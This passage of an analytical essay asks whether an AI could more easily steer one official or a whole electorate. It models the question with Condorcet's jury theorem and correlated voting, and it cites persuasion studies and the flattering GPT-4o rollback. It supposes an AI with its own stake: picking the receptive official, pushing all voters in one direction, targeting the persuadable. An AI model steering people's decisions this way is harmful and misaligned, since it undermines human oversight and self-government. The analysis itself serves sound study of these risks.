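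Leaders can also keep full records of what they ask a chatbot and what it answers. After the reports about Grok, two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, demanded that the White House preserve every official exchange with a chatbot. According to InternetUA's *Трамп може радитись з ШІ щодо важливих політичних рішень* (2026), they cited the Presidential Records Act, and the White House replied that it keeps all the documents it has to keep. AFP's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) reports that the lawmakers worried a privately controlled chatbot's answers could be wrong or manipulated. Records can expose such answers afterwards, but they don't stop a leader from acting on them the same evening.

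### One mayor or another

Almost no experiment has tested the same AI on the same question with both a powerful principal and an electorate. The studies of politicians compare individuals with other individuals, and they report averages, from which a town's one mayor may differ.

An example shows how much the choice of mayor matters. Suppose again that one conversation shifts opinion by 13.9 points on average, with an assumed standard deviation of 10, and that a mayor approves the port if they rate it above 50. The last column adds an adviser who starts at 42, talks to the AI separately and can veto the port.

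| Mayor's starting rating | Shift needed | Chance of approval, mayor alone | Chance of approval, with adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2 | 88% | 64% |
| 42 | 8 | 72% | 52% |
| 30 | 20 | 27% | 20% |
| 15 | 35 | 2% | 1% |

Replacing the most receptive mayor with the most hostile one cuts the AI's chance by a factor of about 50, while adding the adviser cuts it by little more than a quarter. A more sceptical adviser, starting at 30, would lower the AI's chance with the first mayor from 88% to 24%. An adviser who reads the same AI-written briefing and follows the mayor's lead would not change the AI's chance at all. These numbers leave out differences in how persuadable people are, which would make the AI's chance vary more from mayor to mayor.

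Suppose, for comparison, that the town's voters would give way half the time. They would be harder to steer than a mayor who starts at 42 and decides alone, but easier than one who starts at 30. Whether one person is easier to steer than the public would depend on whom the town put in charge.

The AI may also be able to influence who the decision-maker is. If either the finance director or the chief executive can approve a project, the AI can ask whichever of them already agrees.

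## Do the errors of many voters cancel out?

A town can let all its residents vote on the port so that the decision doesn't depend on who is mayor. Some residents will be gullible and others stubborn. Some will misread the AI's figures in favour of the port and others in favour of the wetland. In a large electorate these mistakes ought to average out, while a mayor's mistake directly affects the decision. This argument has the firmest mathematical basis of all the reasons to expect a public to resist steering.

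### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published the central result in 1785. An odd number of people choose by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each person picks the correct option with the same probability p, which is greater than one half. Their votes are independent, so knowing whether one person is right doesn't help predict whether another is. Under these conditions, a larger group is always more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as it grows (Mossel 2020, *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*).

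If p is 0.51, one voter is right 51% of the time. A majority of 101 such voters is right about 58% of the time, a majority of 1,001 about 74%, and a majority of 10,001 about 98%. The expected share of correct votes is always 51%, but the actual share varies less as the number of voters grows. When voters are close to evenly divided, the standard deviation of the share is about 50/√n percentage points, which is 5 points for 100 voters and 0.05 points for a million. With a million voters, the share of correct votes almost never falls below half.

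The theorem assumes there is a correct answer, and a choice between a port and a wetland may not have one. For questions about steering, we can instead count a resident's vote as an error if it differs from the one they would have cast without the AI. Suppose the AI's muddled answers make 10,000 of a million voters switch sides, each equally likely to switch in either direction. The two groups of switchers will typically differ by only about 100 people, so the result changes only if it was already extremely close.

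### A shift that everyone shares

An AI that steers voters aims for a particular outcome, so its effects on different voters needn't cancel. It can cause a systematic shift, which is a change in the same direction across many voters that has one cause. If a million independent voters each choose the port with probability 0.495, the port gets 495,000 votes on average, with a standard deviation of 500. That average is ten standard deviations short of half, so the port almost surely loses. If the AI raises every voter's probability by one percentage point, to 0.505, the port almost surely wins.

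If a mayor decides alone, the same shift raises the port's chance only from 49.5% to 50.5%, and the decision still depends mostly on luck. Among a million independent voters, random errors nearly cancel out, so the shift almost certainly determines the result.

In *The Phases of Hierarchy*, McCaul (2026) models populations that keep revising the policies they live under and finds that a majority's response to a small bias grows with the square root of the number of voters. The same statistics make Condorcet's large juries accurate, and they apply equally to a bias that an AI has planted. In an evenly split electorate of a million, a shift of 0.01 percentage points, or 100 votes, raises a side's chance of winning from 50% to 58%.

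A shift can also break Condorcet's condition that p exceeds one half. If an AI lowers p from 0.51 to 0.49, adding voters makes the wrong result more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes how this can happen by accident. Even when a secret ballot stops votes from influencing each other, voters rely on much of the same evidence, which sometimes misleads nearly all of them. In a version of the theorem that allows for this, as the group grows, its chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence points the right way, plus half the chance that it is neutral. If a traffic forecast that every resident relies on has a one-in-five chance of being badly misleading, the town can't be more than 80% reliable, however many people vote. An AI that writes the forecast can lower that limit.

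### Real results are uncertain

The jump from certain defeat to certain victory depends on the unrealistic assumption that anyone can know, a week before a vote, that each resident will choose the port with probability exactly 0.495. Polls miss some people, turnout varies, and late news can sway everyone at once.

Suppose instead that the port's expected share is 49.5% but the actual share varies around this with a standard deviation of 3 points. To win, the port needs to beat its expected share by half a point, or a sixth of a standard deviation. If the variation follows a bell curve, it wins about 43% of the time. A one-point shift raises the expected share to 50.5% and the chance of winning to about 57%. The AI has gained 13 percentage points instead of nearly 100, though that is still 13 times what it would gain from the same shift in a single principal.

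The comparison changes when the vote isn't close. In the table, the port's expected share of the vote equals the probability that a single principal would choose it.

| Support for the port, before and after the shift | Gain in the port's chance, single principal | Gain in the port's chance, voters |
|---|---|---|
| 49.5% to 50.5% | 1 point | 13 points |
| 44.5% to 45.5% | 1 point | 3.3 points |
| 39.5% to 40.5% | 1 point | 0.05 points |

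With this much uncertainty, a one-point shift helps the AI more against the public than against one principal if the expected result is within about seven points of a tie. Further from a tie, the public is safer. The 3 points of uncertainty are an assumption, and doubling them would halve the AI's gain in a close vote to between 6 and 7 points.

Equal shifts aren't equally easy to produce, though. In the earlier example, the mayor who rated the port at 42 had a 72% chance of approving it after one conversation. To move a million voters by one point, the AI has to win over 10,000 more people than it loses. The calculation measures the effect of a shift but not the work needed to produce it.

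### Voters who err together

Independent voting would make the share uncertain by only 0.05 points, so an uncertainty of 3 points has to come mostly from things that affect many voters at once. Statisticians describe this with a correlation r, which is 0 if two people's votes are unrelated and 1 if they always match. When every pair of n voters has correlation r, their average varies as much as that of a smaller number of independent voters:

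effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If the correlation r between voters' errors is 0.01, 1,000 voters are equivalent to about 91 independent ones, 10,000 to 99, and a million to just under 100. The equivalent number of independent voters cannot exceed 1/r. An uncertainty of 3 points corresponds to a correlation of only 0.0036, or about 280 independent voters.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) approximates a correlated majority as an independent one of this smaller size. Under that approximation, with r = 0.01, the shift from 0.495 to 0.505 raises the port's chance from 46% to 54%. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* gives an extreme example in which all voters choose the same candidate, one with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. A shift in p then affects the result among a million voters exactly as it would with one voter. So correlation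 removes the public's protection against random error, but it also makes a small push by the AI less decisive, because other shared influences may outweigh it.

*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) analyses voters who sometimes copy an opinion leader, which could be a newspaper or a chatbot, and otherwise use their own judgement. If the leader is as likely to be right as the voters are, and each voter copies the leader with probability π, the correlation between two votes is π². Voters therefore need to copy the leader only one time in ten to produce a correlation of 0.01.

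Measured correlations can be far higher. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli 2026), nine AI models judged how 1,000 pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from independent judges with the same error rates. Human annotators were more independent, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across three sets of such tasks. These results suggest that a town consulting nine AI models would get far fewer than nine separate opinions, though we can't infer from errors on language puzzles how strongly votes on a port would be correlated.

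Checking whether votes are unusually correlated could miss steering completely. In Karge's model, the covariance between two votes, which is their correlation before scaling, is π² × q(1 − q), where π is the probability that a voter copies the leader and q is the probability that the leader backs a given option. An AI that always backs the port has q = 1, so it adds no covariance. If independent voters who would choose the port 45% of the time copy this AI one time in ten, they choose the port with probability 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.505. In a large enough electorate, this takes the port from almost certain defeat to almost certain victory, while the votes remain independent of each other.

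Conversation between voters also makes their votes correlated. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) models a town where voters start out knowing nothing and repeatedly copy people they meet, including a few leaders who never change their minds. Suppose three leaders favor the right option and two favor the wrong one. If voters always imitate, each is eventually right 60% of the time, and any two votes have a correlation of one sixth, however large the town is. The town therefore never has more than six effective votes, and a very large town is right about 69% of the time. If voters listened only to the leaders, each would still be right 60% of the time, but their votes would be independent and a large town would almost never be wrong.

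Adding one committed leader on the wrong side would cut the 69% to 50%, and an AI that posts constantly from an online account might fill that role. But the model needs on the order of n² attempts to update a vote before it reaches these figures, where n is the number of residents. In a town of 10,000, that is about 10,000 attempts per resident. Some voters may also do the opposite of what they hear, and if even a small fixed fraction of updates are reversed in this way, the majority in a very large town becomes no more accurate than a coin toss. The model is therefore a better guide to a small community that discusses a question for a long time than to a country before a referendum.

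The effective number of voters can also mislead. Braha and de Aguiar review work showing that the same correlation between pairs of voters is compatible with very different majority accuracy. Suppose a million voters vote independently on 99 occasions out of 100 and all follow the same coin toss on the other. Their correlation is about 0.01, so the formula gives about 100 effective voters and predicts that a one-point shift in each voter's probability of choosing an option would change its chance of winning by 8 percentage points. But a shift from 0.495 to 0.505 would change the result on almost all of the 99 independent occasions. How easily an AI can steer correlated voters depends on whether a shared influence affects them nearly all the time or only occasionally determines their votes.

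### Random noise and close votes

Errors can also enter after people have made up their minds. Mossel considers voting machines that record the wrong vote 1% of the time, independently for each voter. If one dictator decides, the machine changes the decision 1% of the time. If a very large number of evenly split, independent voters decide by majority, the chance that the errors change the winner is

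arccos(0.98)/π ≈ 6.4%,

where 0.98 is the correlation between a voter's intended and recorded vote. So in this model the crowd is more fragile than the dictator. A two-stage system does worse still: if many equal districts each pick a winner by majority and the winner of most districts takes the election, the errors change the result about 16% of the time. Mossel also shows that no rule that gives both options an even chance resists this noise better than a dictator. Among rules under which no single voter has much influence, majority voting is essentially the best.

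Errors do largely cancel in this model, but the vote is so close that the few left over can still change the winner. When a million people vote as if by coin toss, the winner's lead is typically around 1,000 votes. Recording 10,000 votes wrongly changes the lead by only about 200, which is still enough to reverse a fair number of such results.

Real elections are seldom that close. *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007) cites evidence that the coin-toss model overstates how often larger American states have close presidential results. If the port leads 52% to 48% among a million voters, its lead is 40,000 votes. Errors in 1% of the votes would shrink that lead by about 800, give or take 200, so the port would still win, while a dictator's decision would still go wrong 1% of the time.

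If the expected result is a tie but the actual share varies by the same 3 points as before, random errors in 1% of the votes change the winner about 0.1% of the time, a tenth of the dictator's rate. Under the same uncertainty, a systematic one-point shift helps an AI 13 times as much against the public as against one principal. Voting therefore protects a town well against an AI that confuses people at random, but in a close vote it makes the town more sensitive to an AI that pushes everyone the same way.

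### The flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that had learned partly from the pooled judgements of its users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes this version as "overly flattering or agreeable". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account of how this happened. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and probably amplified the problem.

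Pooling ratings removes individual quirks but keeps any preference that most raters share. Suppose, for illustration, that users are 2 percentage points more likely to give a thumbs-up to a flattering reply than to a plain one. With 500 ratings of each kind, the difference has a standard error of about 3 points, so the preference could easily go unnoticed. With 500,000 of each, the standard error is 0.1 points, and a training process that follows the ratings will reliably learn the preference for flattery.

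OpenAI's checks before launch shared some of this weakness. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But those users probably shared the taste for agreeable replies that had skewed the ratings, so their approval added little independent evidence. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the formal tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

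Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model was trying to change what users wanted, so this is an example of a shared bias surviving aggregation rather than of an AI steering a public. The ratings also differed from a vote in several ways. Users who clicked thumbs-up were judging one reply, and no one had asked them how ChatGPT should treat everyone else. They chose whether to rate at all, and there was no debate beforehand about what the ratings would do. The ratings didn't need a majority to have an effect, so even a slight preference could influence training, whereas in a vote it would matter only if it overcame the margin. OpenAI also decided how much the ratings counted and could overrule them.

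After the rollback, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behaviour. If users voted on whether ChatGPT should flatter them, a majority might well vote no, even if many of them had clicked thumbs-up each time it did.

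## Do party loyalty and rival sources of information protect an electorate?

An AI that pushes every voter the same way can decide a close vote, but some voters may not change their minds. Many people have backed one party for years, and they hear from its opponents, the press and their neighbours. Research on election campaigns gives good reason to think such voters are hard to persuade.

### What campaigns achieve close to an election

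In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) reviewed 40 experiments on American campaigns and ran nine more. In a typical experiment, a campaign wrote to, phoned or visited a random selection of voters, and researchers later compared their choices with those of voters it had not contacted. In the reviewed experiments on general elections, contact during the last two months shifted the vote by an average of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.29 to 0.55, so the true effect could easily be zero.

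Kalla and Broockman's explanation is mostly that, after weeks of news coverage, voters have already heard most of both sides' arguments and remember the ones they care about, so stressing one again does little. Most also choose by party label, because few Americans now hold views that would pull them away from their usual party. Contact more than two months before the vote seemed to shift voters by about 2 points on average when researchers measured the effect immediately, but the studies that checked again later found no remaining effect.

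Inattention to campaigns can't be the whole explanation for the lack of effect. The nine new studies tested doorstep conversations, in which voters certainly heard the message, and nearly all of those conducted close to a general election still found no effect. This matters because inattention would protect voters from leaflets but not from an AI they had chosen to talk to. Rival campaigns cancelling each other out doesn't explain the result either, because the experimenters chose at random whom to contact, so the other side couldn't single out those voters to reply to.

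Campaign contact moved more votes where the ballot carried no party label. The effect was about 3.2 points in ballot measures, in which voters decide a question directly, and about 4.5 points in primaries, though the estimate for primaries is very imprecise. Kalla and Broockman (2017) also report in *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* that one organisation ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign to find persuadable voters, which gained it 5.6 extra votes per 100 conversations in one state.

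A town's vote on its port would be a ballot measure, so the near-zero figure for general elections would not apply unless the parties took sides. The canvassers also worked from a script, while an AI can answer whatever a voter raises.

### Talking to an AI about the candidates

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested AI conversations during campaigns for three national elections and one state ballot measure. In the election studies, participants rated their preference between two candidates on a scale from 0 to 100, said how likely they were to vote, and named the policy issue that mattered most to them. In the American study, half named a personal quality instead. Participants then exchanged a few rounds of messages with an AI that argued for a randomly chosen candidate, and answered the questions again. The researchers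 told the AI to be polite and rely on facts. Participants knew it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

The main estimates compare people who talked to one AI with people who talked to the opposing AI. In Canada and Poland, the researchers also tested AIs they had told to avoid facts and evidence.

| Vote | Participants | Gap between opposing AIs (points) | Gap when the AIs avoided facts |
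|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | Not tested |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Polish president, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 |
| Legalising psychedelics in Massachusetts, 2024 | 501 | 22.7, among 193 people without strong views | Not tested |

These gaps overstate what one AI achieves because they combine two pulls in opposite directions. In Canada, the share of participants who said they would vote for the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, differed by 8.4 points between the two groups, but it rose by only 5.0 points among those who talked to the pro-Carney AI. The American AIs added 2.1 points to Kamala Harris's vote and 1.4 to Donald Trump's. David Rand, also a senior author of this study, said that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). That is closer to the 8.4-point gap in Canada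 than to the 5.0-point gain from the pro-Carney AI.

Reports of the study usually quote the results for people who initially supported the other side. After a conversation about policy, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris and likely Harris voters moved 1.5 points towards Trump, while opposition voters in Canada and Poland moved about 10 points, according to a summary on The Good Men Project. The 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect of traditional video adverts. Roughly a third of the American effect remained after 41 days, according to the *Peer Review File* (2025) published with the study, so these shifts fade much as those on policy questions do.

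The researchers fact-checked thousands of the AIs' statements and found most of them accurate, but in all three countries the AIs arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that this happened even though the models had instructions to stay factual. Because the errors mostly favored one side, they wouldn't cancel out across many voters.

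### Why Americans moved less

The American gap was less than a third of the Canadian and Polish ones, which looks like evidence that entrenched views protect people. Americans did hold more tightly to their starting positions. Their initial preference and, to a lesser extent, the AI they talked to accounted for 94% of the variation in their final ratings, compared with 79% in the other two countries.

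Some of the difference comes from the design, because only the American study included conversations about personality, which worked less well than those about policy. Its results imply a gap of about 2.0 points for personality and 3.8 for policy, which is still far below 10.

In the American and Canadian studies, an AI's gain in votes didn't differ significantly between people who had favoured its candidate and people who had favoured the rival. If loyalty were the main protection, committed opponents should have resisted more than other voters. The AIs seem to have changed some opponents' minds and persuaded some lukewarm supporters to vote. The effect of banning facts also counts against the idea that partisans ignore unwelcome evidence. Still, the American AIs changed only about two votes in 100, so nearly everyone kept their candidate.

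Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump that a few more facts made little difference. This fits both Kalla and Broockman's account and Canada, where Carney had become party leader only weeks before the election. A referee proposed other explanations, including polarisation, the study design and the number of parties. Three elections are too few to tell these explanations apart.

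The Massachusetts result is more informative because it concerns Americans in the same autumn. Among people without strong views on psychedelics, those who talked to the AI for legalisation ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those who talked to the AI against it. Even strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards legalisation compared with a control group, while strong supporters moved 5.6 points away from it. The groups were small, with only 99 strong opponents, but effects this large are unlikely to be due to chance. American voters therefore seem much better protected in the presidential race, where they know the candidates and party labels, than they are in general. Most questions about what an AI should aim for would be more like the ballot measure than the presidential race.

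The American result is also easier to reconcile with the older field experiments than it first appears. Lin and colleagues held the AI conversations about two months before the election and measured the effect immediately, conditions under which ordinary campaign contact also seems to work. If the 2.9-point effect faded to a third, about 1 point would remain, or half a point for each AI, which is near the top of Kalla and Broockman's range for contact close to an election. The comparison is rough because a rating isn't a vote. If the Canadian effect faded at the same rate, about 1.7 points per AI would remain, well outside that range.

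### Loyal voters on both sides

Even complete loyalty protects an election result less than it protects each loyal voter. Suppose 10,000 residents vote on the port. 4,500 follow a party that wants the port, 4,700 follow one that wants the wetland, and nothing will change their minds. The other 800 split evenly, so the wetland wins by 5,100 to 4,900. To reverse the result, the AI needs 101 people to switch, the same number it would need if nobody were loyal to any party.

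Loyalty reduces the number of voters who could be persuaded. The AI now has to win over 101 of the 400 uncommitted voters who prefer the wetland, or about one in four. If everyone were open to persuasion, it would need only one in 50 of the wetland's 5,100 supporters. Loyalty makes the result safe when it is lopsided enough. If 5,001 voters were loyal to the wetland, for example, no amount of persuasion could win the vote for the port. But in a closely divided town like this one, the 9,200 loyal voters mostly offset each other and leave a small group to decide. In theory, polarisation can even help a campaign that targets its messages.

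With one principal there is nobody to offset, so the result depends, as before, on which side the mayor starts from.

An AI can also make loyal supporters more likely to vote without changing their minds. 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections* describes how researchers in the American study told the AI to encourage its candidate's supporters to vote and discourage opponents from voting. Encouragement raised supporters' stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points, which would mean 25 extra votes per 1,000 supporters if people did what they said, but discouragement had no detectable effect. In Canada, the AIs had no significant overall effect on supporters' likelihood of voting. Most participants everywhere had already said they were certain or nearly certain to vote.

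### Asking a chatbot how to vote

Voters without firm loyalties may still have different sources of information. If an AI misleads one resident about the wetland, a neighbour who reads the local paper can correct the mistake, provided the neighbour and the paper haven't relied on the same AI.

In a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered American voters, 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots, according to caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026). Young voters and voters of colour were the most likely to do so. Many more people would see AI-written summaries in Google Search without meaning to consult an AI. According to a Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), about half of American adults used chatbots by June, up from a third in 2024, so plenty of existing users could start asking them about politics.

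Some people use chatbots to judge their other sources. In a poll reported in anchorchange's *Voters are using AI to fact check*, voters who had used AI for political information, or might do so, most often named summarising political topics (44%) and checking facts (43%) as uses. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a newspaper is right still has two sources, but may well believe the chatbot when the two disagree.

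Others use them to fill in the ballot. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) describes how Robert Siebelink, a Californian Democrat facing 61 candidates for governor, gave Claude a copy of the ballot. In under half an hour, he had chosen a candidate for governor and completed the rest. Claude at first declined to tell another voter, Mia Taylor, whom to support. When Taylor asked for strategic options and for links to progressive groups, it recommended a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles.

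Rand says in the same article that chatbots tend to mirror their users' views. If so, they push conservatives and progressives in opposite directions, and much of the effect cancels out in the vote count. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, warns in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) that mirroring can make voters more confident without teaching them much. Flattery can affect a mayor the same way. But mirroring doesn't push voters in a shared direction, which is what would let an AI choose the winner.

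Other influences do push voters in one direction. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that chatbots probably favour candidates who are more prominent in local news and on social media, since their views are easier to find. Campaigns have started to publish material in formats that chatbots are more likely to use, such as bullet points. A well-organised port campaign could therefore influence residents through a chatbot that had no bias of its own.

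Chatbots also make many mistakes. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, and nearly 36% contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). An answer with correct facts could fail for using a poor source, so the 90% sounds worse than it is. Local questions may be harder still. Finn, Bell and colleagues found in *Why we should be wary of what GenAI tells us* that answers about the midterms drifted towards national politics and sometimes included invented details.

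Chatbots did better on foreign propaganda. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), they correctly debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time, and one expert said teachers would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with a search engine. An AI may therefore be a good defence against other people's falsehoods, but a record of correcting them would also make voters more inclined to trust an AI that had an interest in the result of the vote.

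### Competing AIs and a shared one

The four chatbots in Forum AI's tests are among the most used in the United States and come from four companies, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. A town with thousands of voters may have only a handful of AI sources, and these can share a bias. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports that Forum AI's experts found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tended to present politically neutral topics with a leftward slant, and Grok with a rightward one. Judgements of slant are open to dispute, but if these are right, a voter who researches a ballot with ChatGPT would correct less of its slant by also consulting Claude and Gemini than by also consulting Grok.

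Whether one AI can change a result depends on how many voters use it. Suppose now that everyone in the town where the wetland leads by 200 votes is open to persuasion. An AI that gains five votes per 100 users, as the pro-Carney one did, needs about 2,000 users to win over the 101 people needed to change the result. At the American rate of 2.1 votes per 100, it needs about 4,700. If 15% of the voters ask chatbots about politics and half of those use the same one, that chatbot has 750 users, which is too few at either rate. If half of all the voters used it, it would have enough users at both rates.

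This suggests that the variety of sources still protects a town with a lead of that size, though the protection shrinks as more people consult the same AI. The estimate assumes that a voter who asks a chatbot for information is as easy to move as a paid participant who has agreed to hear one side, which no study has tested. The estimate also uses results for candidates, and the Massachusetts experiment suggests that an AI would need fewer users to change the outcome of a ballot measure.

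When both campaigns have AIs, their efforts may largely cancel. The American AIs added 2.1 points to Harris's vote and 1.4 to Trump's, so if every voter talked to both and the effects added up, Harris would gain only about 0.7 points. But the effects would cancel like this only if the two AIs were of similar quality and reached similar numbers of people. In Canada, the AI for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, added 7.2 points to his vote when it could use facts and 2.5 when it couldn't. A campaign whose AI knew much less about the issues than its rival's would be at a similar disadvantage.

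An AI that most of the town uses, and that has its own stake in the port, would have no opponent of equal reach. The wetland campaign could print leaflets, but residents might ask the AI whether the leaflets were true, and the campaign might have used the same AI to draft them. Kalla and Broockman expect persuasion to fail when voters have already heard both sides' arguments. If one AI supplied most of what residents knew about the port and the wetland, it could keep them from hearing both sides, and the long record of failed campaigns would then be weak evidence that the AI would fail too.

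Competition between AI companies doesn't fully protect voters, because competing AIs can share an interest. Two AIs might disagree about a town's port but both benefit if the town gave AI systems a larger budget. Voters who compared their answers would see them debate the port but not the budget.

So far, this kind of steering is hypothetical. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots got facts about voting wrong and recommended candidates before the midterms. A chatbot could do either without having a goal of its own. Outsiders would have trouble ruling out such a goal, however, because, as Batista told NPR, the companies don't disclose how they train their commercial models or how the models choose sources.

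### Dislike of AI campaigners

Voters could also protect themselves by refusing to talk to an AI that is trying to persuade them. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain in early 2026 to imagine hearing from a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. The description randomly varied whether the campaign used a human or a chatbot and whether it aimed to inform or persuade.

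On seven-point scales, people rated contact through an AI chatbot as less acceptable than contact through a human, by 0.58 points in the United States and 0.55 in Britain. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it and said they would be more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. But they were about as willing to take part in the conversation. The difference was 0.02 points in the United States and −0.03 in Britain, both indistinguishable from zero.

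In Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations even responded somewhat more favourably to a chatbot, relative to a human, than other people did. An AI might therefore reach some voters who would refuse to talk to a canvasser. The British participants were reacting to a written description, and people may behave differently when a real chatbot contacts them. But dislike alone seems a weak defence, and it doesn't apply when voters start the conversation themselves to ask about their ballot. In Lin and colleagues' study, an AI swayed participants even though they knew it was an AI trying to persuade them.

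Voters' dislike of AI in campaigns might matter more as a deterrent. A campaign that would lose goodwill by using AI has a reason to hold back, but an AI that hides its aim loses no goodwill until someone finds out.

### Warning voters in advance

Prebunking means refuting a false claim before people meet it in full. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 5,432 registered American voters in the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign. GPT-4o supplied warnings about rumours of inaccurate voter rolls or non-citizens voting, either as an article or in a structured chat. A control group received material on another topic. Everyone then read real articles that made the false claims and rated how far they agreed with the claims, from 0 to 10.

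The warnings lowered belief in the rumours by 0.32 points, from a starting average of about 4.7. Reading the articles without a warning raised belief by about 0.19 points, so the warnings more than offset that increase. Among the 4,385 participants questioned again after the election, the difference was still 0.20 points. Belief in rumours that the warnings hadn't covered also fell, by nearly half a point. Confidence in the national election rose by 0.16 points at first, but the later difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Once people knew who had won, Republicans' confidence rose sharply, by far more than any effect of the warnings.

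Such warnings are easy to produce, and the articles seemed to work about as well as the chats, although too few people received articles to detect a small difference. But the effect is modest, equivalent to about 3 points on a 100-point scale. Republicans, whose belief in the rumours started at around 7 out of 10, still believed them much more than Democrats did.

A town can use this method if it knows which falsehood is coming. It would help against a rumour that the wetland breeds disease, but not against an AI that tells each resident a different set of true facts in favour of the port. A general warning about the AI's motives may be more useful in that case because it doesn't depend on predicting the argument. In the AI literacy experiment described earlier, such a warning halved the political effect. Residents would have to hear it from someone other than the AI, but many of them now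 ask a chatbot whether a warning is true.

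## How many voters must be won over, and can an AI find them?

Even if most voters are hard to persuade, an AI needs to persuade only enough of them to overturn the result. Suppose a million people vote and the wetland beats the port by 51% to 49%, or 510,000 votes to 490,000. If 10,001 wetland voters switch sides, the port wins by two votes. Each switch closes the gap by two because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. Keeping a wetland voter at home, or getting a port supporter to vote who would otherwise have stayed at home, closes the gap by only one, so the AI would need 20,001 such changes for the port to win.

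To steer a single principal, an AI has to win over one person it can't choose. Steering the public takes about 1% of the electorate, but these can be any 10,001 of the 510,000 wetland voters. If the AI could find the most persuadable ones, it wouldn't matter how firmly the other 499,999 held their views.

### Close elections and landslides

Official counts show how much the necessary number varies.

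| Vote | Winner's lead | Switches needed | Share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president 2000, Florida | 537 | 269 | 0.005% |
| US president 2020, Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin | 42,918 in total | 21,461 | 0.18% |
| Colombian peace referendum, 2016 | 53,894 | 26,948 | 0.21% |
| French president 2002, second round | 20,012,924 | 10,006,463 | 32% |

In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes, which gave him the presidency although Al Gore had over half a million more votes nationwide. In 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by about seven million votes nationwide, and about 3.5 million Biden voters would have had to switch to Trump to reverse that lead. But the electoral college, in which each state has a fixed number of votes, would have tied if 21,461 Biden voters in three states had switched, fewer than one for every 160 needed to reverse the national lead. The House of Representatives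 would then have chosen the president with one vote per state, and Republicans held most of the state delegations.

To benefit from this, an AI would have had to know which states to work on. The final polling averages put Biden about eight points ahead in Wisconsin, but he won it by 0.6 points. An AI that trusted the polls would probably have worked on other states.

In France, Jacques Chirac beat Jean-Marie Le Pen with 82% of the vote, so about four in ten Chirac voters would have had to switch for Le Pen to win. Nothing in the persuasion experiments suggests that an AI could persuade that large a share of voters to switch in a presidential election.

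### How many votes an AI would have to control

Mathematicians have studied how many votes one party must control to force a result. They call the voters under its control a coalition, even if the members have never met. In the simplest model, everyone outside the coalition votes by tossing a fair coin.

Suppose the AI controls k of a million votes and casts them all for the port. About half of those voters would have chosen the port anyway, so the port's expected total rises by k/2. The total also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 500. For the port to win 97.5% of the time, its expected total must be 1.96 standard deviations above half, so

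k/2 = 1.96 × 500, which gives k = 1,960.

Controlling 1,000 votes would give the port an 84% chance of winning. The number needed grows with the square root of the electorate, so with 100 million voters it is 19,600, which is ten times as many votes but only a tenth of the share. If a dictator decides, the AI needs to control only one vote to win every time.

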